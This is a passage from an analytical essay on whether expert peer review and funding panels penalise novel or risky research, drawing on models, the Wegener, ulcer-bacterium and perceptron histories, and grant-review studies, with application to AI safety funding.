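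O'Connor's model is about how risky research is, not how novel it is. The statistician who borrows a method from fish counting has an unusual idea that is easy to teach, so a research group built on it could multiply as fast as a conventional one. A theorist whose results depend on rare insight would leave fewer successors, even if every reviewer admired her.

O'Connor presents the model as showing how conservatism could arise, not how it actually does. The community in her model has a fixed size, and every new laboratory descends from an old one. AI safety has grown so fast that many of its researchers must have come from outside the field, and they may have brought habits they didn't learn from its senior researchers. That should weaken the effect. The effect would be stronger if most newcomers trained under a few established groups and needed their recommendation to get a job.

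### When everyone takes the same advice

Researchers can also become more alike because they consult the same source. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated what happens when that source is an AI tool. They represented a research plan as 20 yes-or-no decisions, with the value of each choice depending on several of the others. For instance, a team developing a drug must choose a method for predicting which molecules will work and a way of running trials with patients, and the best choice of one may depend on the other.

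A hundred simulated researchers start with random plans, each made up of 20 decisions. In each round, a researcher may copy her most successful neighbour, try changing one decision she has the expertise to judge, or consult the AI tool. The tool covers only ten of the decisions. Its simplest version recommends the choices of whoever is currently doing best, without considering the rest of each user's plan.

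This uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average. Researchers who used the tool in moderation still ended up with better plans than a community without it when the ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten. When the two halves depended more on each other, the tool gave little or no lasting benefit, and heavy use did harm. Researchers who could judge only five decisions themselves often kept a small gain. Those who could judge 15 improved quickly at first but frequently ended up with worse plans than they would have had without the tool, because they all settled on a mediocre plan too early.

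Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Recommending a random choice from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the two halves of the problem were fairly independent. Personalised advice, which identified the single change that would most improve a particular researcher's plan, helped much more widely. At low rates of use, it preserved or even slightly increased diversity. However, the personalised tool had perfect information about each researcher's plan and the effect of every change.

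In the simpler version, a respected senior researcher who told everyone to copy the most successful group's methods would have the same effect as the computer adviser, and so would a funder who wrote those methods into its application form. In a small field, one such researcher could reach nearly everybody. The advice would be most useful to newcomers with narrow training and could do the most harm to colleagues who could already search widely on their own.

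The simulated researchers had a large advantage over real ones because they saw at once whether a recommendation improved their plan and ignored it if it did not, so bad advice wasted only a turn. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do much more harm in practice, because people seek advice where they are least able to judge it and may not discover a mistake until much later. An AI safety researcher who adopts a poor way of testing models may not find out until a developer has relied on the results.

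## What famous rejected discoveries can and cannot show

Critics of expert consensus usually argue from history rather than from models, naming scientists whose colleagues dismissed an idea that later proved right. The same few names recur (a post addressed to alignment researchers lists eight). Two of the best known cases are Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move and the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A third case, neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up by 1970, is closer to AI safety because AI was then a young field with very few funders.

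### Wegener and the moving continents

In 1915 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener published a book proposing that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. This would explain why their edges fit together, why distant continents have similar fossils, and why traces of one ancient ice age are scattered over almost half the earth, even in hot deserts. On Wegener's map these traces clustered around the South Pole, which impressed even his critics, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

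The physicist James Trefil says scientists debated Wegener's book widely in Germany, where opponents doubted the evidence and could not think of anything able to move a continent. They were right that the forces Wegener suggested, which came from the earth's rotation and the pull of the sun and moon, could not do so. Both are orders of magnitude too weak, according to *Wegener Continental Drift*, a short history of the theory.

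However, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the usual explanation that the theory failed because it lacked a mechanism. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these currents drag the continents along. Geologists at the time read his papers widely, but most American geologists remained hostile. Geologists now accept his basic idea.

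Oreskes gives three reasons why American geologists rejected continental drift. They thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses at once, whereas Wegener seemed to have picked one and then looked for evidence. His theory also conflicted with a model of the crust that American surveyors had used very successfully to predict small variations in gravity. Finally, geologists worked out past climates by assuming that the present is a guide to the past, and moving continents made that assumption less safe. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that similar fossils appeared on separate continents because narrow land bridges had once joined them and later sunk. They had no evidence for the bridges apart from the fossils, but many American geologists accepted the idea.

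Geologists were therefore right to reject the forces Wegener proposed as the cause of drift, but the Americans who dismissed every form of drift went further than their evidence allowed. *American Intransigence* (2007) makes a similar argument about the papers from a 1926 symposium against Wegener. The same American geologists accepted land bridges on weaker evidence, so their blanket dismissal of drift looks like suppression. But this dismissal was mostly American, and Europeans were receptive to drift much earlier, as Oreskes notes in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*.

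How much harm the delay did is less clear. Geologists changed their minds in the 1960s because of new measurements of magnetism in rocks. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry parallel stripes that record each reversal of the earth's magnetic field. By 1966 researchers had found the stripes, partly in data the US Navy had funded for military purposes. Pellegrini (2019) quotes the view that earlier scientists had no techniques for testing drift rigorously. A friendlier reception in 1930 would have won Wegener more supporters, but it might not have produced the magnetic evidence sooner.

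### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren found corkscrew-shaped bacteria in patients' stomach samples. The physician Barry Marshall joined him in 1981, and they came to believe that the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers, which doctors then blamed on acid and stress. *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) tells the heroic version, in which the medical elite refused to listen. Marshall swallowed the bacteria in 1984, but he developed an inflamed stomach rather than an ulcer, and one man's illness could not show what causes ulcers in general.

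Doctors had reasons to wait. Many healthy people carry the bacterium, and it might have been settling in stomachs that were already damaged. To find out whether it caused ulcers, researchers had to clear the infection in some patients and see whether their ulcers returned less often than other patients' did. They also had to work out which combination of drugs would clear it. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published a trial of this kind in 1988, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

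That was eleven years after the two men reported the bacterium in 1983. The trial came five years after their report, in 1988, and other groups then needed time to repeat the result. More eager doctors might have shortened the delay by a few years, but not by decades. Given the evidence available in 1984, doctors were right not to change their treatment yet.

Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. But that delay concerns how quickly doctors change their habits rather than how experts judge a new idea.

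The critics' account fits the 1950s better. According to Now I Know's *Gutting One Out*, two researchers concluded in 1957 that antibiotics helped ulcer patients. Experts at a congress the next year largely assumed the researchers were wrong, because an American study had reported that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Around the same time, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated his own ulcer with antibiotics, recovered, and spent years promoting the treatment. His recovery was weak evidence, since ulcers often heal by themselves. But if the congress dismissed the 1957 result only because it contradicted an earlier study, that was suppression. Radomski and colleagues found that researchers had mostly dropped the bacterial theory before the American study appeared, so neglect probably caused much of the delay before Warren.

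### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

An artificial neural network is made of simple units that multiply each signal they receive by a number called a weight, then add up the results. Researchers train the network by adjusting the weights until it gives the right answers. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt announced a network called the perceptron, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. His rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which a program applies written rules to symbols. In the usual story, two of these rivals, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such networks could not do some very simple tasks, after which funders withdrew and research almost stopped until the 1980s. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems.

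For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed people on both sides of the dispute over neural networks. His conclusions need some caution because he holds that one side's technical superiority results from how a dispute ends and so cannot explain the ending. He could therefore never conclude that Minsky and Papert won because they were right. But the interviews are useful whether or not one accepts his theory.

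The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, which severely limited what it could compute. A single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, switches on if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. For the unit to switch on only when exactly one input is 1, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*, and *t* cannot be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this, but adding a second layer does, because an intermediate unit can detect that both inputs are 1 and block the output.

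Researchers knew about this long before 1969. Olazaran found the same example in a 1961 review article, and Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons in 1962. But researchers had no reliable way to train two layers. They could measure the error in the final output, but not how much each intermediate unit had contributed to it.

This problem drove two of the three main groups out of the field, and both could see without reading *Perceptrons* that their work had stalled. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In the mid-1960s it turned to antennas and other signal-processing problems, where its method for training a single layer worked very well. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute was also stuck and running out of money, and in about 1966 it switched to building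 a robot with symbolic methods.

But Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons since the late 1950s, so his criticism had an effect before the book appeared. He and Papert began the project around 1963, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop funding for work they thought misguided. Their theorems were about networks with one layer. For networks with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension was sterile, and they said it was important to find out whether this was right. Many readers still took the book as a case against the whole approach. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that the potential of more complex perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but by then few people were left to pursue the point. Olazaran later argued that the official version of the dispute took hold because it gave symbolic AI legitimacy.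 In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert compared the standard history to a fairytale.

Rosenblatt was failing to raise more money well before 1969, partly because he did not promise practical uses, according to Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research. Denicoff said his agency could offer tens of thousands of dollars, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. From about 1965 US science funding grew more slowly, and for 1970 Congress told the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him earlier, doubted that a larger machine would have achieved much. But ARPA's preference affected other people's choices. The Stanford Research Institute group needed up to two years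 to persuade ARPA to fund its robot, in part because some of the people it had to convince disliked perceptrons.

The solution to the training problem was a method called back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986. The units of the 1960s jumped from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually made no difference to the output and gave no hint about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly. The error can then be worked out backwards from the final layer. If an intermediate unit has output *h* and feeds later units through weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, its share of the error is

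*h* × (1 − *h*) × (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …)

where *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the errors of the later units. Rosenblatt had suggested passing errors backwards in 1962, without finding an effective rule. By 1969 engineers who designed control systems were using very similar mathematics, but neural network researchers did not take it up. That was neglect.

One person, a Harvard doctoral student named Paul Werbos, did make the connection and worked out an equivalent method in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky also remembered the idea, and said it learned too slowly and was likely to get stuck on a poor solution. Werbos's committee wanted something more too, and he finished his 1974 thesis by applying the method to political forecasting. This is the closest the story comes to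 suppression, but Werbos gave his account after the method had become famous, and Minsky's objections were technical. They were better reasons to doubt that the method would be useful than to avoid trying it on a small network.

The computers of the time were too weak for most useful networks, but they could have shown that a two-layer network can learn. Papert said the 1986 experiments were small enough to run in the 1960s. A network for the two-input problem above needs only nine adjustable numbers, and a computer of 1970 could have trained it in minutes. A network from the 1990s that learned backgammon took far more computation, about 2 × 10¹³ calculations. In the comments on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, one reader estimated that $10,000 worth of hardware could have trained it in about a day in 1970. But the estimate assumes that a dollar then bought a million calculations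 per second, which is far too cheap. The fastest computers of 1970 cost millions of dollars and managed perhaps ten million calculations per second, so one of them would have needed about 23 days. A computer engineer added that a neural network uses all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program needs only a small amount of expensive circuitry.

A few people kept neural network research going through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen and David Willshaw in Europe, Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and James Anderson and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. Much of it moved into neuroscience and psychology, away from the main centres of AI. In the early 1980s a group based in San Diego brought some of these researchers together with psychologists who were dissatisfied with symbolic models. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for it.

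Experts were right that single-layer perceptrons could not do what Rosenblatt hoped. They dismissed networks with more layers based on intuition and several groups' failure to train them, and at least part of that dismissal was suppression. Much of the later delay was due to neglect, because hardly anyone was left in AI to propose the work. Twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, though computers also became much cheaper in that time. The idea did have a second route, which premise 4 requires critics to deny, but that route ran through other disciplines with their own judges. A new approach to AI safety would have the same chance only if researchers in some other field had a reason to want it.

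### The rejections nobody remembers

Like the cases in Barber's catalogue, these three show how experts come to reject a good idea but not how often they do, because people remember rejections only when the idea turned out to be right. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 unconventional proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reject 80% of the sound ones and 99% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound |
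|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 2, which end up in textbooks | About 10, which researchers later drop |
| **Rejected** | 8, which become famous if somebody revives them | About 980, which almost everyone forgets |

Defenders can again cite a low error rate, since only 8 of about 988 rejections (less than 1%) were mistakes. Critics can point out that those 8 were 80% of the 10 sound ideas.

The defender's figure is weak evidence of the reviewers' skill. Since 99% of the proposals were unsound, reviewers who rejected everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time. The critic's figure is also a poor measure, because a funder could reduce it to zero by accepting everything and paying for 990 unsound proposals. The reviewers' skill is easier to see in the proposals they accepted, about one in six of which was sound, compared with one in a hundred overall.

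Which figure matters most depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to believe a rejected idea should stay doubtful, given the figure of 8 in 988. A developer choosing a safety method to rely on should care most about the ten unsound proposals that got through. A funder who hopes to find a few valuable ideas and can tolerate failures should focus on the 80%.

Suppose such a funder relaxes its standards and rejects only 40% of the sound proposals and 90% of the unsound ones. It then funds 6 sound ideas instead of 2, but about 105 projects in total instead of 12. Each additional sound idea requires funding about 23 more projects. If a small pilot study costs $50,000, that comes to about $1.2 million per additional sound idea. This is cheap if one of those ideas prevents a serious accident, but expensive if most of them bring only small improvements.

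A long list of famous mistakes wouldn't reveal the reviewers' error rate either. Among 100,000 proposals with the same mixture, 1,000 would be sound, and reviewers who wrongly rejected only one in ten of those would still make 100 mistakes that critics could cite. The list could also be too short, because a sound idea that nobody ever revived looks just like an unsound one. To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, researchers have to start with all the proposals the reviewers saw, including the ones they rejected, and find out how good each one was.

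## What experiments and records show about expert review

Researchers can seldom measure a panel's error rate directly, because funders usually keep rejected applications secret and unfunded projects have no results to judge. Some researchers have therefore run a grant competition as an experiment, while others have studied grants that came up for renewal or traced what happened to rejected papers. Most of these researchers first need a way to identify novel work.

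### How researchers measure novelty

Researchers usually measure novelty by counting unusual combinations, on the theory that new knowledge mostly recombines old knowledge. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes measures based on combinations of journals in a reference list, of keywords and of chemicals. Some measures count only combinations that nobody has made before, while others also count rare ones. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of keywords. If 6 of those pairs have never appeared in a published paper, about 9% of the proposal's combinations are new.

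Such measures detect ideas imported from other fields much better than they detect dissent within a field. The statistician who adapts a method for counting fish would score highly, because few papers draw on both ecology and AI testing. A mathematician who rejects an assumption the whole field makes, but cites the same papers as everyone else, would score low.

Reviewers' ratings of a paper's novelty are hard to separate from their opinion of its quality. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, had its reviewers rate novelty in 2022 and 2023. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) used the papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. ICLR had accepted nearly all of the first group and rejected nearly all of the second. Novel papers may be better, or reviewers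 may call a paper novel because they like it, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Liu and Zhai also tested ten automated ways of judging novelty, and none did consistently well. The best ones detected when an identical or reworded paper already existed, but they were much less reliable when several earlier papers each contained part of the argument.

### An experiment with 150 grant proposals

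Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within an American medical school's grant competition for research on diseases of the hormone system. Applicants submitted 150 proposals, each setting out a hypothesis and an approach in about six pages. The evaluators were 142 of the school's own researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it.

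Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They measured closeness by comparing each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults.

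This is the opposite of the cognitive cronyism that Travis and Collins described, in which panel members favour their own school of thought. Unlike panel members, these evaluators worked alone and had no colleagues to persuade. Boudreau and colleagues mention a study by Danielle Li of NIH committees that knew the applicants' names and discussed their proposals openly. In that study, the committees were more likely to fund applicants who cited their members.

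The novelty result matters more for premise 2, that experts rate unconventional proposals below their merit. Boudreau and colleagues compared proposals with similar topics, formats and authors' records, using 689 scores for applicants from inside the university, the only ones for whom they had the necessary details. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones. The drop came mostly from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so the evaluators seem to have liked new ideas up to a point.

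This is close to a direct measurement of the novelty penalty, but the evidence is weaker than for the effect of expertise. Researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. The 689 scores also cover only about 50 proposals, since each had about 14 evaluators. Without the adjustments for topic, format and author, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that the gap generally grew as they adjusted for more differences, because a hidden difference between the proposals would then be a less likely explanation. But the small unadjusted gap means that the most novel proposals did almost as well in the actual competition as the least novel ones.

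Boudreau and colleagues could not observe the quality of the proposals directly, so they used the applicants' publications and citations as a proxy. They admit that highly novel work may have worse results on average, in which case some of the low scores were correct. Otherwise, adding more evaluators would not help, because averaging does not remove an error that all the evaluators share.

Other studies of grants mostly find that applicants who do novel work fare worse. Ke and colleagues describe a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a 2018 review, concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

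### Risky grants and novel grants

Reviewers may object more to a novel proposal's risk than to its novelty. Gallo and Schmaling's *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022) reports a mock-review experiment in which scientists read comments on a proposal and then scored it. The risks described in the comments predicted the scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for the same preference in real decisions. Pierre Azoulay had also led the study of what happens when star scientists die. The two researchers examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. At the end of a cycle, a scientist can apply for another, and a panel compares the application with its competitors. About 45% of the grants won renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt judged how risky each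 grant was from the papers it had produced, using four measures:

| Measure | What made a grant risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between its most and least successful papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cited its work without citing the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
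| Pivoting | It combined topics that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | It combined topics that nobody else funded through the same panel that year had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

Grants with more novel papers were more likely to be renewed, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants.

The two studies counted different things as novel, so this result does not necessarily contradict Boudreau and colleagues. Azoulay and Greenblatt treated a combination of keywords as novel if it had first appeared in any medical paper within the previous three years, so a scientist who quickly joined a fashionable new topic would count as novel. "Standing out" comes closer to what critics mean by an unconventional approach, because it compares scientists with others in their own area. The study therefore gives critics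 some support, though the gap for standing out is the smallest of the four.

The figures are correlations, and they cover only scientists who had already won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see who applied for renewal or read what they proposed. They assumed that a project risky in one cycle would stay risky in the next. Panels may also have refused to renew some of these grants because the work was going badly. A large gap between a grant's best and worst papers, for instance, could reflect either boldness or uneven quality.

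Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that panels were too cautious. First, on most of their measures, panels penalized risk more heavily for new investigators and for scientists in novel areas, where results are hard to predict and exploration should be most useful. Second, among the grants that panels renewed, riskier ones tended to produce papers that patents cited more often. If risky projects do better once funded, panels may have been holding them to a higher standard.

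The second argument has a weakness, because funded risky projects can be worth more on average than funded safe ones even when a panel applies the same standard to both. If safe projects are worth anything from 4 to 6 and risky ones anything from 1 to 9, spread evenly, and the panel funds everything above 5, the funded safe projects will be worth 5.5 on average and the funded risky ones 7.

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists across Europe. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win its grants. They lost out mainly in the first round, when panel members saw only a short project description and the applicant's CV.

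Applicants adapt their plans to what they expect from a panel. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick awards, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (2018) compared five Dutch and European project grants with three prizes whose winners had not proposed a particular project. The grant proposals contained risky elements, but applicants had placed them where they could fail without endangering the rest of the project. The study covered only eight awards, too few to establish how common this practice is.

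### Finished papers

Journals seem to treat novel work more favorably. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They rated a manuscript as more novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

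Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured conventionality, by whether most of a manuscript's references were in familiar combinations. The most conventional fifth had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. Manuscripts that were both novel and conventional generally did best. They made a few very unusual connections and otherwise stayed close to existing research. Manuscripts that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse.

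Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations varied little with novelty overall, although reviewers for the physics journals slightly favoured it. At *Cell*, editors choosing between papers with equally good reviews accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel. *Cell* competes for striking results, so its editors may be unusually keen on them.

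The study has an important gap because Teplitskiy and colleagues generally needed a published version of a paper to measure its novelty, and they could not find one for 46% of the papers that *Cell* rejected. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional papers and accepts 30 of each. If 30 of the rejected novel papers and only 10 of the rejected conventional ones remain unpublished, researchers will calculate acceptance rates of 30/70, or 43%, for novel papers and 30/90, or 33%, for conventional ones. The journal will appear to favour novelty even though it treated both groups alike. Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same preference for novelty when they measured it in manuscripts as originally submitted to *Cell*. This shows that revisions did not create the pattern, but it does less to rule out bias from the missing papers.

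If the result is sound, the most likely reason journals and funders differ is that journals judge finished papers and funders judge plans. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers treat the two differently. In the model, reviewers value results that change their minds. A result can do that only if reviewers doubted it beforehand, and applicants for funding don't yet have results to overcome that doubt.

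Suppose it would be worth 10 to confirm a surprising hypothesis and 2 to confirm an expected one, and reviewers think the first has a 10% chance of being true and the second 90%. The proposals to test them are then worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the reviewers prefer the expected one. Once both teams have convincingly confirmed their hypotheses, the papers are worth 10 and 2, so the same standard leads the reviewers to prefer the surprising one.

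On this account, a novel plan can get a low score without being suppressed if reviewers judge its chances correctly, as Boudreau's evaluators may have done. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies of plans and papers also used different measures of novelty in different fields. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy said only that novel ideas "may still be disfavored at earlier stages".

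There is also evidence that journals are often right to reject a paper. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) followed papers that one journal rejected and another later published. For 93% of journals, the papers they rejected earned fewer citations than the median paper in the journals that published them. Grant panels have a weaker record. Schweiger and colleagues conclude that panels may be able to separate sound proposals from flawed ones but struggle to rank the best. In the studies they reviewed, the best rejected applicants had citation records about as good as the winners'.

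### What panels do with disagreement

A panel can turn down a proposal that some of its members admire. In an experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, evaluators who learned that others had given lower scores reduced their own by more than evaluators who learned of higher scores raised theirs. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 4. After seeing each other's scores, the first might drop to 6 while the second rises only to 5. The average then falls from 6 to 5.5, although neither has learned anything new about the science. If both had given the proposal 6, its average would not have changed.

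Many funders also rank proposals by average score, which ignores disagreement. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of reviewers' scores. The researchers preferred projects with high averages, but they also preferred projects that had divided the reviewers. This second preference was strongest among those who knew the most about a project's subject. Carson and colleagues estimated that accounting for these preferences would change the decision on about one project in ten. However, they measured what scientists would like to fund, not whether divisive projects turn out better.

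Teplitskiy and colleagues found about as much disagreement over conventional manuscripts as over novel ones, and Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals. These findings cast doubt on the assumption, common among critics, that a divisive proposal is a novel one. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, risk was a source of disagreement, so a funder that rewards disagreement may end up with riskier projects without getting more novel ones.

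### Lotteries, golden tickets and longer grants

Funders have tried several ways of limiting the panel's power. In one, the panel removes weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this in one of its schemes, and applicants there favour the practice by about two to one (Wang, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, 2026). The philosopher Shahar Avin argues in detail in *Mavericks and lotteries* (2019) that random selection protects unconventional work.

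Suppose 40 proposals are good enough to fund, 8 of them are unconventional, and there is money for 10. If the panel scores each unconventional proposal slightly too low, it may fund none of them. A lottery among the 40 would fund two of them on average. But a lottery can't help unconventional proposals that the panel has already removed as weak, so it corrects only a mild penalty for novelty.

Choosing grants by lottery does little harm if the panel's ranking near the cut-off is mostly chance anyway. Wang cites an Australian study that estimated 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. In a natural experiment in the United States, a federal stimulus law briefly gave the NIH more money, and its heart institute funded 165 grants whose scores would normally have been too low. Per dollar, these had about the same citation impact as 458 grants that met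 the usual standard.

A golden ticket lets each reviewer fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used a version of this since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials for 2027. The idea fits Kuhn's view that a new theory needs a few early backers. It assumes that the lone supporter knows something that the panel's average score hides, although the average may instead be correcting that reviewer's mistake.

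A funder can also choose people and leave them alone for longer. In *Incentives and creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared NIH grants with awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Schweiger and colleagues report that the long-term approach produced more breakthroughs from risky research than short grants with goals fixed in advance. Wang considers this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the amount of exceptional work.

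Funding people still depends partly on expert consensus, because somebody has to choose them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute selects scientists with outstanding records, who already benefit from the Matthew effect. So the study supports giving proven researchers more freedom, as Stanford also recommends, but it offers less guidance about unknown applicants with strange ideas.

### Do lone supporters find better papers?

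Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes every reviewer's score even for rejected papers, so Wang could check which ones a different rule would have accepted. The sample excludes 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale.

One rule rescued the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another picked papers that seemed to have a lone supporter, based on the gap between their highest and second-highest scores. For example, scores of 8, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 5, 5 and 4, but the first paper has a gap of 5 and the second has none. Wang adjusted the gap for the average score and the number of reviewers, so that the rule would not simply pick papers that everyone liked. Each rule could rescue a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted that year. Wang then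 compared the rescued papers' citations over two years with those of all papers submitted that year, and with those of the papers a lottery would have picked from the rejected ones.

Papers with the highest average scores were 6.6 percentile points above the lottery. Those with a lone supporter were 1.1 points below it, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between the two groups was 7.75 points, with a 95% interval of 4.35 to 11.09. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, in which only one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. Their citations were almost identical.

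This is evidence against the idea that an enthusiast usually sees what the rest of the panel has missed. It also suggests that a funder with a little extra money should first consider the proposals that only just failed. But the golden tickets were hypothetical, and a reviewer who can give as many high scores as she likes may be much less careful than one who has a single ticket to use. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and did not measure which of them were novel. The papers were also already finished, and if Gross and Bergstrom are right, unconventional work needs the least protection at that stage, so a lone supporter might be more useful in judging plans.

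Wang cites one study of proposals at ARPA-E, an American energy agency where programme directors can choose projects without following the review panel. The directors tended to pick proposals that had divided the reviewers, and those projects did about as well in the short term as others.

A more basic problem is that citations are a weak measure of an unconventional idea's worth, and they often come late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles from 2001 in every discipline. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run but less likely to be highly cited at first, so a two-year count would miss most of their success. Much of that success came from other fields, while their own field cited them no more than it cited ordinary papers.

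Citations also come largely from the community whose judgment is in question. Chemists ignored Polanyi's theory of adsorption for about two decades after physicists removed the main objection to it. Judged by citation counts during those years, the experts who rejected it would have looked right.

Averaging also makes rare successes hard to detect. Suppose one rule picks 100 papers that all reach the 60th percentile, and another picks 99 at the 50th and one that founds a new field. The second rule appears much worse because even the field-founding paper can't score above the 100th percentile, which leaves the average at only 50.5. Wang acknowledges that the result for average citations does not rule out an advantage among the most exceptional papers, and suggests looking for one by following the proposals that Villum's reviewers have actually chosen to rescue since 2017.

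## Who judges and pays for AI safety research, and do they agree?

Most studies of grant review concern public agencies, where panels of scientists score written proposals. AI safety has some programmes of that kind, but foundations with salaried grantmakers provide much of its money, and AI companies pay for research by their own employees. In late 2026, six sorts of evaluator matter:

| Evaluator | Who decides | What they look for | How an outsider gets in |
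|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | Staff or expert panels | A large reduction in serious risks from AI | Open calls, small-grant funds, or an approach from the funder |
| Government institutes and agencies | Officials, often with expert reviewers | Fit with a programme's stated subject | A formal application |
| AI companies | Research managers, plus the staff who approve publications | Value to the company as well as to safety | A job, or selection as an outside partner |
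| Training programmes | Organisers and mentors | Promise, and fit with a mentor's work | A competitive application |
| Machine-learning conferences | Volunteer reviewers and senior organisers | Good work by machine-learning standards | Anyone can submit a paper |
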